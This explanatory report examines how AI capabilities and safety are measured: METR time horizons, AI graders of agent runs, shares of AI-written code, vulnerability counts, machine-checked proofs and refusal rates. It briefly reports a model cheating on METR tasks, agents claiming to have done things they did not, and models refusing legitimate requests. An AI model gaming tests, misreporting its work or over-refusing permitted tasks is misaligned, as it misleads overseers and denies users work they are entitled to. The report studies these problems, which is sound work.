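The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, though all three come from the same runs. METR does not consider any of them a robust measure of what the model can do.

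Counting cheating as failure makes sense for someone who wants to know how often the model does a task as instructed, but it may understate the model's ability, because the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success gives credit for work the model did not do. Leaving the runs out would do little harm if cheating were spread evenly across tasks, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most at this level. According to the news site The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR calls any horizon above 16 hours unreliable.

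The rule applies only to detected cheating. METR searches for cheating with AI models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people then review the suspicious runs. Any cheating that goes unnoticed counts as success in all three rows of the table.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, but it based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says that this did not change its conclusions, but that readers should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

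Critics also question whether time horizons apply to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses data released by OpenAI and Google to argue that AI systems handle much shorter tasks inside those companies than the benchmark suggests. He also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon, at an 80% success rate, grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than projected from METR's chart. Real work is a better guide to usefulness than tidy tasks, but it is harder to compare over time, because a better model's success rate can stay flat if staff give it harder work.

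METR has since changed its tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the new results in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says the new set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that called for judgement. One such task was to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

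## How reliable are AI models that grade other AI systems?

Developers can use tests to grade code, but tests cannot measure whether a financial presentation looks professional or whether an agent's written answer gives users what they asked for. Developers often use AI graders for these judgements, and also to decide whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. In the best audits, these graders agree with people on about nine verdicts in ten. Even then, counts based on their verdicts can be much too high or too low, and a grader that is given only the information the agent had will miss some errors.

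### From a run to a verdict

When an agent carries out a task on the web, it leaves a log of its actions, a series of screenshots and a final answer to the user. An AI grader receives some or all of this, along with the task and instructions for judging the agent's work.

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares three AI graders. The grader that came with the WebVoyager benchmark gets the screenshots and the final answer, but not the action log. WebJudge gets the action log and a few relevant screenshots, but not the final answer, because agents sometimes claim to have done things they didn't do. The researchers' own grader, the Universal Verifier, gets the screenshots, the action log and the final answer.

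The Universal Verifier first writes a rubric, a list of criteria for success. One task was to find the face wash that a men's magazine rates best and buy it on Amazon. The criteria were to identify the product, find it on Amazon and take the purchase as far as the agent was allowed to go. A model then scores every screenshot for relevance to each criterion, and the verifier awards points using the most relevant screenshots. It also checks for things the user didn't request, such as an extra item in the cart. Finally, it decides, yes or no, whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. Grading one run with 47 screenshots took 65 calls to a model.

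A bad rubric leads to bad verdicts. In early versions of Rosset and colleagues' grader, the model invented requirements, such as ticket details for a task that asked only for a concert and some songs by the performers. When the model wrote the rubric and scored the agent's run in a single call, it tended to choose criteria that the agent had already met, so the researchers had it write the rubric before showing it the run.

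Success rates also depend on what counts as success. If a login page blocks an agent that has made no mistakes, the Universal Verifier gives it full marks for conduct but marks the outcome as a failure. Microsoft's agent Fara-7B had a success rate on WebVoyager tasks of 49% by conduct and 38% by outcome, compared with 75% under WebVoyager's own grader.

A scripted check compares the final state of a website, or its server's log, with what the task required. *Back to Basics* (Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent had to search a map for coffee, set the minimum rating to four stars and open a particular café. One agent opened the right café but never set the rating. A script can catch this because the server's log contains no request with that rating. But it may reject an agent that completed the task in a way the script's programmer hadn't thought of.

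### Agreement beyond chance

Researchers usually test an AI grader by comparing its verdicts with people's. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of runs on which the verdicts match. It can be high even for a useless grader. If people judge that an agent failed 90 of 100 runs, a grader that marks every run as a failure will agree with them 90% of the time.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

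kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose another grader judges the same 100 runs as follows:

| | People: success | People: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: success | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Grader: failure | 2 | 82 | 84 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The grader agrees with people on 90 runs. If it had assigned its 16 successes at random, it would have matched people on an average of 1.6 successes and 75.6 failures, or 77.2 runs. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.772) ÷ (1 − 0.772), or 0.56. The grader that marks every run as a failure also has 90% raw agreement, but its kappa is 0.

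A kappa of 0.56 is much better than nothing, but half of this grader's 16 successes are false.

Rosset and colleagues got similar numbers with real runs. They hired contractors to judge 106 runs by Fara-7B on Online-Mind2Web, another web benchmark. The Universal Verifier matched the human labels on 88% of the runs, with a kappa of 0.58. The published error rates imply that people counted about 17 runs as successes. The Universal Verifier accepted about 19, of which about 7 were failures. Its total was close to the human count only because it also missed about 5 real successes. WebVoyager's original grader accepted about 68 of the 106 runs, which would give a success rate of 64%, compared with 16% from the human labels.

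The researchers describe the Universal Verifier's false positive rate as near zero. It was 1% on 140 runs that their colleagues had labelled, and 8% on the contractors' runs. The researchers had used the 140 runs to develop the grader, so 8% is a better guide to its false positive rate on new runs.

### How good are the human labels?

The contractors judged each run twice, first without the Universal Verifier's verdict and then after reading its verdict and reasoning. They changed about one in six of their judgements on outcomes. Of the 34 changes, 31 were from success to failure.

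Some of these were clearly corrections. In one run, the agent was looking for the cheapest used Porsche that met several conditions. A contractor had passed the run because the agent set all the right filters, but the AI grader pointed out a cheaper car in the filtered results. People can also defer to a confident explanation, however, and the experiment cannot distinguish deference from correction.

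Rosset and colleagues conclude that their grader agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another, but this does not hold for the contractors' first judgements. Before the contractors read the grader's reasoning, their kappa was 0.39 with the grader and 0.57 with one another. After they read it, their kappa with the grader rose to 0.63.

The researchers also checked labels from AgentRewardBench, a set of 1,302 web runs that experts had judged. They sampled 30 runs that the experts had marked as successful, and their own expert judged 8 of them to be failures. In one of the 8, the agent had to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it opened one with a phone screenshot.

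The eight runs are 27% of the sample, but with only 30 runs the true share could plausibly be between 14% and 44%. The figure also comes from one person applying the team's own guidelines. Still, if these eight runs were failures, AgentRewardBench would penalise a grader for correctly rejecting them.

### AI graders against scripts

Pham-Dinh and colleagues built 65 imitation websites and graded every run on them twice, once with scripts that checked the server's log and once with an AI grader, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, which read the log, the screenshots and a rubric. They first tried both methods on recordings of people doing the tasks, copies of those recordings cut off just before the last required step, and empty runs. Both were right in more than 98% of 549 cases. The test was easy because the researchers had kept only recordings whose full version the scripts accepted.

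The researchers then audited 120 of the 3,759 runs that ten real agents had produced on an earlier version of the tasks. They sampled more heavily from the groups where the graders disagreed, and a person judged each run without seeing either grader's verdict.

| Verdicts | All runs | Runs checked | Real successes among those checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both passed | 1,235 | 30 | 30 |
| Both failed | 2,256 | 30 | 3 |
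| Only the AI grader passed | 187 | 36 | 34 |
| Only the scripts passed | 81 | 24 | 19 |

(The paper's figures for the last group don't quite add up, because it credits the scripts with 19 correct verdicts and the AI grader with 7, out of 24.)

After weighting each group by its size, the researchers estimated that the AI grader agreed with the person on 92.2% of runs (95% interval 84.5% to 98.1%) and that the scripts agreed with the person on 88.9% (81.0% to 94.8%). These intervals overlap too much to show that the AI grader was better overall. But when the AI grader passed a run that the scripts failed, it was nearly always right, which suggests that the scripts were rejecting valid work. A second person agreed with the first on 93.2% of the runs that neither found unclear, so the AI grader had little room to do better.

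The largest source of error was the runs that both graders marked as failures. If 3 in 30 of those runs were actually successes, both graders missed about 226 successes, roughly three quarters of the AI grader's estimated errors. Comparing the two graders could not have revealed these errors, because the graders agreed. The estimate is rough, since a sample result of 3 in 30 is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 2% to 27%.

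### Too lenient or too strict

A single agreement score also doesn't show which way a grader errs. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) distinguish over-acceptance, when a grader passes something that people failed, from over-rejection, when it fails something that people passed. They had four graders judge 396 criteria for personal-assistant tasks, such as whether an agent had sent a message. People judged that 40% of the criteria were met.

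The F1 score in the table runs from 0 to 1. It combines the share of unmet criteria that the grader caught with the share of its rejections that were correct. The counts are averages over three passes.

| Grader | F1 | Over-acceptances | Over-rejections | Criteria counted as met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | 0.955 | 15 | 6 | 43% |
| AutoRubric | 0.934 | 23 | 7 | 44% |
| Archipelago | 0.842 | 6 | 80 | 22% |
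| Agent-as-a-Judge | 0.827 | 49 | 30 | 45% |

Archipelago and Agent-as-a-Judge have similar F1 scores, but a developer who used Archipelago would report that the agents met 22% of the criteria, while one who used Agent-as-a-Judge would report 45%. Archipelago judges from a text version of the files that changed, so it may have no evidence of what an agent did in a messaging or calendar app. Gandalf can open the files and query the apps itself. Dücker and colleagues, who built Gandalf, have not released this dataset, so outsiders can't check the comparison.

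One released dataset contains 2,464 grading criteria from 24 investment-banking tasks. Two bankers judged whether each criterion was met and agreed on 92.1% of them, with a kappa of 0.82. A senior reviewer settled the differences. When the AI grader Gandalf ran on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, it counted 66% of the criteria as met, the same share as the reviewer. When it ran on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, its F1 score was slightly lower, at 0.849 instead of 0.864, but by the published error counts it counted only about 56% as met. A developer who changed the grader's model between two reports could therefore show a decline of about ten points even if the graded work had not changed.

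Which error is worse depends on how the grader is used. If developers train an agent on the grader's verdicts, accepting bad work rewards the agent for it, while rejecting good work may only slow the agent's learning. Dücker and colleagues did not measure either effect.

### Blaming the agent for the grader's errors

When a grader rejects a correct answer, a tally counts it as a failure by the agent. In Zheng and Hsu's data-analysis experiment, the AI grader credited 70 of the agent's 72 correct answers with the help of follow-up prompts, but would have credited only 25 from the agent's first responses alone.

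The other 45 would have looked like mistakes in data analysis, but most were problems of presentation. The agent is partly at fault when nobody can find its answer, but fixing that requires a clearer format rather than better statistics.

The agent needed a follow-up prompt on 64% of all tasks, but on 79% of those about categories (35 of 44), often because it had printed frequency tables full of other numbers. Yet it did best on the category tasks, passing 80% of them under the strict automatic grader. An evaluator who looked only at the first responses might have concluded that the agent was weak on categories.

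### Reading the same misleading output

Some errors are missed by both the agent and the grader. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) studies a research assistant for the archive of the Pilsudski Institute in New York. One of the assistant's search tools returned at most 20 documents and began its output with "Found 20 document(s)". The archive held 4,772 documents for 1920, but an agent that read this output could tell a user that there were exactly 20. A grader that compared the answer with the output would find that they matched.

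Jeffries built 40 test cases around four kinds of fact that a tool's output omitted: how much of a document the tool had searched, how many results it had left out, whether a page number was an estimate, and whether an ID number referred to a document or to a scanned page. He gave three models from different companies the same tool results in two wordings, one that omitted the relevant fact and one that stated it. Each model answered five times per case and wording, for a total of 1,200 runs.

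For the first three kinds of omission, the fuller wording cut the share of answers with unsupported claims from 62–100% to 0–20%. For ID numbers, the share fell only from 100% to 94%.

Jeffries tested the graders by writing one false answer for each case and having three models judge whether the tool's output supported it. For the first three kinds of omission, the models accepted the false answer in all 90 judgments with the incomplete wording and in none of the 90 with the fuller one. For ID numbers, acceptance fell only from 18 of 30 judgments to 14 of 30.

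Jeffries took 46 false answers that agents had written and varied both the question put to the graders and the evidence, because it might seem unfair to ask a grader whether an answer is supported and then fault it for accepting a false one. Two models from companies other than the agent's judged each answer.

| Question | False answers accepted, tool output only | False answers accepted, with the missing facts |
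|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 96% | 61% |
| Is the answer correct? | 98% | 0% |

Asking the graders about correctness made no real difference until they also had the facts. Using graders from other companies didn't help either, because they still read the same output as the agent. The Air Force's estimates of cargo destroyed in Laos were a similarly weak check on its truck counts, because both relied on the crews' reports.

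Jeffries chose the cases because he already knew about the defects, so his figures do not show how often such omissions occur. The fuller wording also included instructions, such as not to tell the user that a word was absent, and these may account for part of the effect. The agents in the experiment could not run another search, which they could do in normal use. But the problem extends beyond one archive, as Jeffries found similar omissions in two popular open-source agent systems, OpenClaw and Hermes. An OpenClaw maintainer accepted his fix.

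### When is an AI grader the better choice?

AI graders work better than scripts when a task can be done in many acceptable ways, or when the answer is buried in a long text. Scripts work better for checking exact facts that a computer has recorded. In the audit by Pham-Dinh and colleagues, scripts matched the person on 98% of steps that involved dragging or drawing, such as setting a slider, and the AI grader matched on 92%, although there were only 23 such steps.

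Scripts are also more consistent than AI graders. The Universal Verifier's kappa varied between 0.64 and 0.71 across repeated trials with identical prompts. But a script can make the same mistake every time. One of Pham-Dinh and colleagues' scripts counted an agent as having joined a meeting even if it had not entered the passcode, and nobody noticed until people audited the runs.

An AI grader can do better than a hurried person simply because it reads everything. Zheng and Hsu's annotator first judged each task from an excerpt of at most 100 characters, and these quick judgements matched the later full reading on 136 of 153 tasks. The AI grader, which read the whole output, matched the full reading on 151. These tasks had single numbers as answers, so they were easier to grade than most agents' work.

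People can easily miss details on longer runs. In one case from Rosset and colleagues, an agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved on a standard score by 6.2%, but the research paper it had opened said 2.8%. The Universal Verifier caught the discrepancy by comparing the agent's answer with the screenshot of the paper.

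## What do counts of AI-written code and AI discoveries measure?

Companies also count what AI systems do in ordinary use, such as lines of code written, software flaws found and theorems proved. These counts can be accurate and still mislead, because a line of code may be useless and a proof may establish something mathematicians already knew. Readers can judge a count better by asking how many steps lie between the thing counted and a usable result.

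### Shares of AI-written code

In April 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced that AI now generated 75% of the company's new code. The figure had been 25% in October 2024 and 50% by the autumn of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May.

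Google and Anthropic count AI-written code differently. Google's figure covers new code that is "AI-generated and approved by engineers", as Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*. Anthropic counts lines that it merged into production and could attribute to Claude. To compare the two figures, a reader would need to know whether Google counts lines, characters or whole changes, and how it counts a line that AI suggested and a person then rewrote.

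Even within Anthropic, the reported share of code written by AI depends on which code is counted. The company's leaders have put it at 90% or more, including scripts and experimental code. In January 2026, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the share was between 70% and 90%, while one engineer, Boris Cherny, said AI wrote all of his code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed an earlier version of the 90% claim.

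Anthropic thinks its 80% figure is too low, because its software misses some of the lines Claude wrote and the other 20% includes files that other programs generated. Another of its figures supports this. Anthropic says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, when Claude wrote very little of it. If people wrote 20% of that code, the typical engineer would be writing 1.6 times as much by hand as in 2024, which seems unlikely now that AI does most of the work.

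An outside measurement avoids the company's interest in a high number, but it relies on a detector that makes errors of its own. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions in the programming language Python. They applied it to more than 30 million sets of changes on GitHub, a website where many programmers store their code, and estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States. This estimate does not contradict the companies' figures, because it is older and covers a much wider group of programmers.

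None of these shares shows how much more work gets done. Suppose an engineer used to write 1,000 lines a month. If AI now writes 800 of those, its share is 80% and output hasn't changed. If the engineer still writes 1,000 lines and AI adds 4,000, its share is also 80%, but output is five times as high. In both cases, AI's lines could be wordy or unnecessary, and the engineer could spend a lot of time checking them.

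Anthropic calls its own eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Its evidence that the code works also comes partly from Claude. An AI grader judged that Claude had succeeded in 76% of May's sessions on the most open-ended tasks. Google gave one example of faster work, a complicated code migration that took a sixth of the time it would have taken a year earlier. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) called the timescales in Google's announcement "pretty impossible to fact-check".

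### A company that doubled its pull requests

A count of finished code changes is closer to useful work than a count of lines of code. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by the number of pull requests each engineer merged per month. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, which colleagues can review before somebody merges it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 of the company's pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

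The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

Some of that increase might have happened without AI. The researchers therefore compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change for colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same in those months. By this method, AI had raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026. For the average month after a developer started using AI, estimates of the increase ranged from 14% to 42%, depending on the method. The researchers did not randomly assign developers to use AI, so they are more confident that AI raised output than about how much.

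Most of the evidence suggests that engineers did not respond to the target by splitting one change into two, though it gave them a reason to. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and output rose when each developer began using AI but changed little when the company announced the target. Developers also produced more new features and bug fixes, not just more routine maintenance. The increase in bug fixes is hard to interpret because the researchers could not tell how many repaired faults that AI had introduced. They say their checks "do not show the value of the added code".

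The quality measures changed little. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid an earlier change did not rise. But the company no longer scrutinized pull requests in the same way before merging them. The share with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share covered by AI reviewers rose from 19% to 84%.

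Multiplying these shares by the output per developer gives rough monthly figures. Pull requests that drew a written comment from a colleague rose from about 8 per developer to 9, while those that no human reviewed rose from about 2 to 14. Most of the growth in the company's chosen measure therefore came from code that people had approved without comment or not reviewed at all. This may be fine if the AI reviewers are good, but a stable merge rate can't show that, and counting reverted changes misses faults that nobody has noticed yet.

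Open-source projects also merge a lot of code that nobody but its author has reviewed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests written jointly by people and AI had no review or comment from anyone else. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covered between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter, those with traces of AI were typically 8.1 percentage points less likely to get a human review. The gap disappeared when the study gave each contributor equal weight, which suggests that a small number of prolific contributors caused it. Counting pull requests shows how much code goes unreviewed, but describing how a typical contributor behaves requires weighting contributors equally.

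### From code to software that people use

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows the work of more than 100,000 GitHub developers through to finished software. It compares developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI. The table shows the combined effect of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer and agents that work alone. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a release is a version of the software packaged for users.

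| What the researchers counted | Level after adopting AI tools (1 = no change) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The same tools thus raised output by 1,630% or 30%, depending on what one counts. The researchers think that people are the bottleneck at the later stages, where somebody has to review the code and decide what to ship. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one makes up for very little of the other. If the two have equal weight, which is a simplification, the relationship is:

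output = (½ × A^−3 + ½ × H^−3)^(−1/3)

Here A is the work arriving from the stage where AI helps, H is the human effort at the next stage, and both start at 1. If A doubles and H stays the same, output rises by 21%. If A grows without limit, output rises by only 26%. For output to grow much further, people would have to do more at the next stage, or AI would have to take over part of it.

The number of releases is also an imperfect measure of useful output, because a team that publishes a new version every month could use AI to put twice as much into each one without changing the count. The researchers also looked at four places where people get software, including Apple's and Google's app stores. New apps had become more common in most of them since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more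 time to find them, and the data can't separate these explanations.

The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use. Much of the code in Google's and Anthropic's figures could be software of this kind, so the 30% is not an estimate of what those companies gained.

### Feeling faster

A trial from early 2025 suggests that developers' own reports of how much faster they work with AI are unreliable. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks on their own projects, and decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. The programmers expected AI to make them 24% faster. Afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster, but tasks had taken them 19% longer with AI.

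The slowdown is weak evidence about current tools, but the gap between belief and measurement is still relevant because companies continue to use workers' own estimates. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic cites METR's findings and expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. In the 2025 trial, tasks took about 1.5 times as long as the programmers believed. If Anthropic's staff were wrong by the same factor, the true figure would be about 2.7 times, but nobody knows whether the same error applies to them.

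METR (2026) tried to update its trial but had difficulty. AI reduced the time tasks took by an estimated 18% for ten returning programmers and 4% for 47 new ones. Both estimates are uncertain enough to be compatible with a 9% slowdown.

The larger problem was that the experiment left out some programmers and tasks. Some programmers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI, and lower pay probably discouraged others. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. AI probably helped most with the missing people and tasks, so METR thinks the real saving was larger, but it calls the data "only very weak evidence" of how much larger. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tried to allow for the missing cases and estimated a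 speed-up of about 20%, using assumptions deliberately chosen to favour a high number.

The time measurements also became less reliable. Several programmers worked on something else while an agent ran, so the hours they recorded for a task no longer had a clear meaning.

### How many software flaws has AI found?

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview to look for vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit) in important software. A month later, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the partners had found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Outsiders could not check that total, because each partner counted its own vulnerabilities and most of the details had to stay secret until the software was safe.

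Anthropic publishes much more about the flaws its models have found in open-source software. Its dashboard, Anthropic (2026), gave these totals on 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings | What Anthropic counts |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected flaw, before any review |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Candidates that an outside security firm examined |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | Real bugs, including ones already known and ones maintainers won't fix |
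| Reported | 5,087 | Findings sent to maintainers, 3,225 of them with no outside review |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Reports to which a maintainer responded |
| Patched | 629 | Reported flaws for which maintainers have released a fix |

Neither the confirmation rate nor the fix rate shows how many of the 37,966 candidates are real. Outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but that rate may not hold for the rest, because the firms have reviewed only a sixth of the candidates and Anthropic sends them the most serious-looking ones first. Maintainers have fixed fewer than 2% of all candidates, but that total includes those that nobody has reviewed or reported. Of the flaws that Anthropic has reported, maintainers have fixed 12%.

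Anthropic made an estimate of this kind in May. Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 findings as high or critical severity, and reviewers had checked 1,752 of them. They judged 90.6% to be real and 62.4% to be both real and of high or critical severity. Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 findings and estimated that they included nearly 3,900 severe vulnerabilities. The estimate depends on the unchecked findings resembling the checked ones, and Anthropic did not describe the 1,752 as a random sample.

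The dashboard does not show how many findings the maintainers themselves consider real vulnerabilities. "Acknowledged" means only that they responded. Anthropic regards patches as a more reliable sign than its firms' verdicts, because a maintainer has to think a flaw is worth fixing to patch it, but says patches lag behind.

The delay explains fewer of the missing patches as time passes. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes dashboard text according to which Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May and knew of patches for 97. Anthropic noted then that many reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers usually get before the details become public. By November that period was long over for all 1,596. Even if all 629 patches were for these flaws, about three in five would still have no known fix. The true share could be lower, because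 some of the 1,596 may have been duplicates and Anthropic can miss fixes that maintainers release without an announcement. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, are also overloaded, and several have asked Anthropic to slow down. A missing patch is therefore weak evidence that a flaw was not real.

Anthropic has also found double counting in its own totals. Its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the number of reported flaws fell between October and November because the company removed many duplicate reports, even though this made its total look worse.

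### What outsiders could check

Anthropic publishes a ledger that lists a hash for each finding. The hash is a code computed from the finding's details, so once Anthropic releases those details, anyone can recompute it to confirm that the details haven't changed. A match shows that Anthropic had recorded the finding by the time it published the hash, but not that the flaw was real or serious.

About five months into the project, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared the ledger with Anthropic's claims. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities. Among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that severe. The difference matters because Anthropic's most prominent claims were about high and critical flaws. Maintainers can also underrate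 flaws in their own software, but the gap is large.

Garrity also found that the dashboard listed 421 patched flaws and the ledger only 202. Anthropic had updated the ledger just twice by then, so the ledger may have been out of date. Because it had more withdrawn or duplicate entries than fixed ones, he suspected that many confirmed findings were false. That inference is weaker, since Anthropic also withdraws an entry when the bug was already known or when it edits the entry's details.

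The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had a much worse experience than the 94% suggests. Of the five findings they received from Mythos, three were false positives, one was a bug with no security impact and one was a real vulnerability. Five reports from one project are too few to disprove a rate based on thousands, but they show that the people who receive the findings can see a very different rate.

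*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with better evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and Mozilla, which develops Firefox, rated 14 of them as high severity. Anthropic later reported that Mozilla had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Mozilla, which had to make the repairs, accepted the flaws as real, although the published accounts come from Anthropic.

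Schneier (2026) complained in June, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic answered requests for details with "trust us". The first complaint is still partly valid. But Anthropic has since released details of some flaws, and the Firefox fixes are hard to explain if the findings were mostly worthless.

All of these figures concern flaws that the models reported. They can't show how many the models missed, because nobody knows how many vulnerabilities a real program contains. Contest organisers can solve this problem by planting a known number of flaws, as the US defence research agency DARPA did in its AI Cyber Challenge. If they plant 50 flaws and a system finds 40, its sensitivity to planted flaws is 80%. But planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than the ones programmers introduce by accident, so the 80% may not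 hold for ordinary software.

### What does a checked proof prove?

Mathematical proofs look easier to count because a computer can check them. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to ten problems that had been open for at least ten years. OpenAI says an early version of its model GPT-6 Astra generated the mathematical arguments. OpenAI's staff helped write them up and translate the proofs into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof against fixed rules of logic.

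Lean users can write "sorry" in place of an unproven step. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's files contained no such gaps. That is very strong evidence that each conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions in the file. A reader still needs to check that nobody has added a convenient assumption as an axiom, which Lean would accept without proof.

The checker cannot verify that the formal statement is the one mathematicians had in mind. For example, nobody has proved Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. But if someone wrote it in Lean with a faulty definition that made every odd number prime, the proof would take one line, because any even number is 1 plus an odd number. Lean would correctly accept that proof. An expert therefore has to read the definitions and the final statement, but this is far less work than checking the 249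 pages that OpenAI published with the proofs.

Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new or important. Somebody has to search the literature for an earlier proof and judge whether other mathematicians care about the answer. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported OpenAI's claim that Astra had resolved, or made "substantial progress" on, decades-old problems. A total that includes both doesn't measure how many problems were solved.

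In October OpenAI released many more results in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, with 722 manuscripts, many with machine-checked proofs. The number of manuscripts is a poor measure of discoveries because one manuscript may settle a famous problem and another only a minor special case. A mathematician also needs to check the argument in any manuscript without a machine-checked proof.

A count of solved problems means more if the reader knows how many the system attempted. OpenAI said that each of its ten solutions in August cost less than $2,000 in computing at its published prices. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it spent $2,000 on without success. If it tried 100 problems at that price to solve ten, each solution would have cost up to $20,000. That might still be a good price, but the model would have failed on nine out of ten problems.

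Some tests fix the number of problems in advance, so nobody can make the success rate look better by leaving out the hard ones. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes one such challenge, First Proof, which in February 2026 gave entrants a week to have AI systems solve ten research-level questions. OpenAI ran a model on all ten and published its attempts in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), where it cautioned that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

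The budget matters too, because a system that gets more attempts will usually solve more problems. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that AI solved 2 of 68 problems with a fixed budget and 5 across all attempts. The lower figure is a better guide for a mathematician with a similar budget, and the higher one is more relevant to whether AI can solve such problems at all.

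## What do counts of failures and incidents say about safety?

Companies want high counts of solved problems or merged code but low counts of failures, so a detector that misses failures makes their results look better. Suppose an AI system gives harmful answers in 20 of 1,000 test conversations. A detector that misses half of them and raises no false alarms gives a failure rate of 1% instead of 2%. If the company builds a better detector that finds 18 of the 20, the reported rate rises to 1.8% although the system hasn't changed. A company that starts looking harder for failures can therefore make its system seem less safe.

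### What does a refusal rate measure?

The simplest safety count is the share of forbidden requests that a model refuses. This count doesn't show whether the model recognises harm or refuses almost everything. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) gives the example of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model that refused 99% of disguised harmful requests. Either explanation fits that result, and only testing the model on harmless requests in the same disguise can show which is right.

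According to the same paper, a broken safety test records by default that no attack succeeded, and nobody looks for a bug after that result. A broken coding test usually lowers the agent's score instead. If the script crashes, the agent gets no credit and its developer wants to know why.

Refusal rates are more informative when the developer also reports how the model handles legitimate requests. In July 2026 Anthropic published both figures for its models working as coding agents. It used 61 malicious requests and 61 legitimate but sensitive ones, such as testing a website for weaknesses, and ran each request ten times.

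| Model | Malicious requests refused | Legitimate requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.4% | 91.6% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.3% | 99.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.0% | 99.8% |

Sonnet 5 looks safest if only refusals are counted. It refused about 20 more of the 610 malicious runs than Opus 5 did, but it also failed about 50 more of the 610 legitimate ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much damage Opus 5's 20 or so extra answers could do, which neither count measures.

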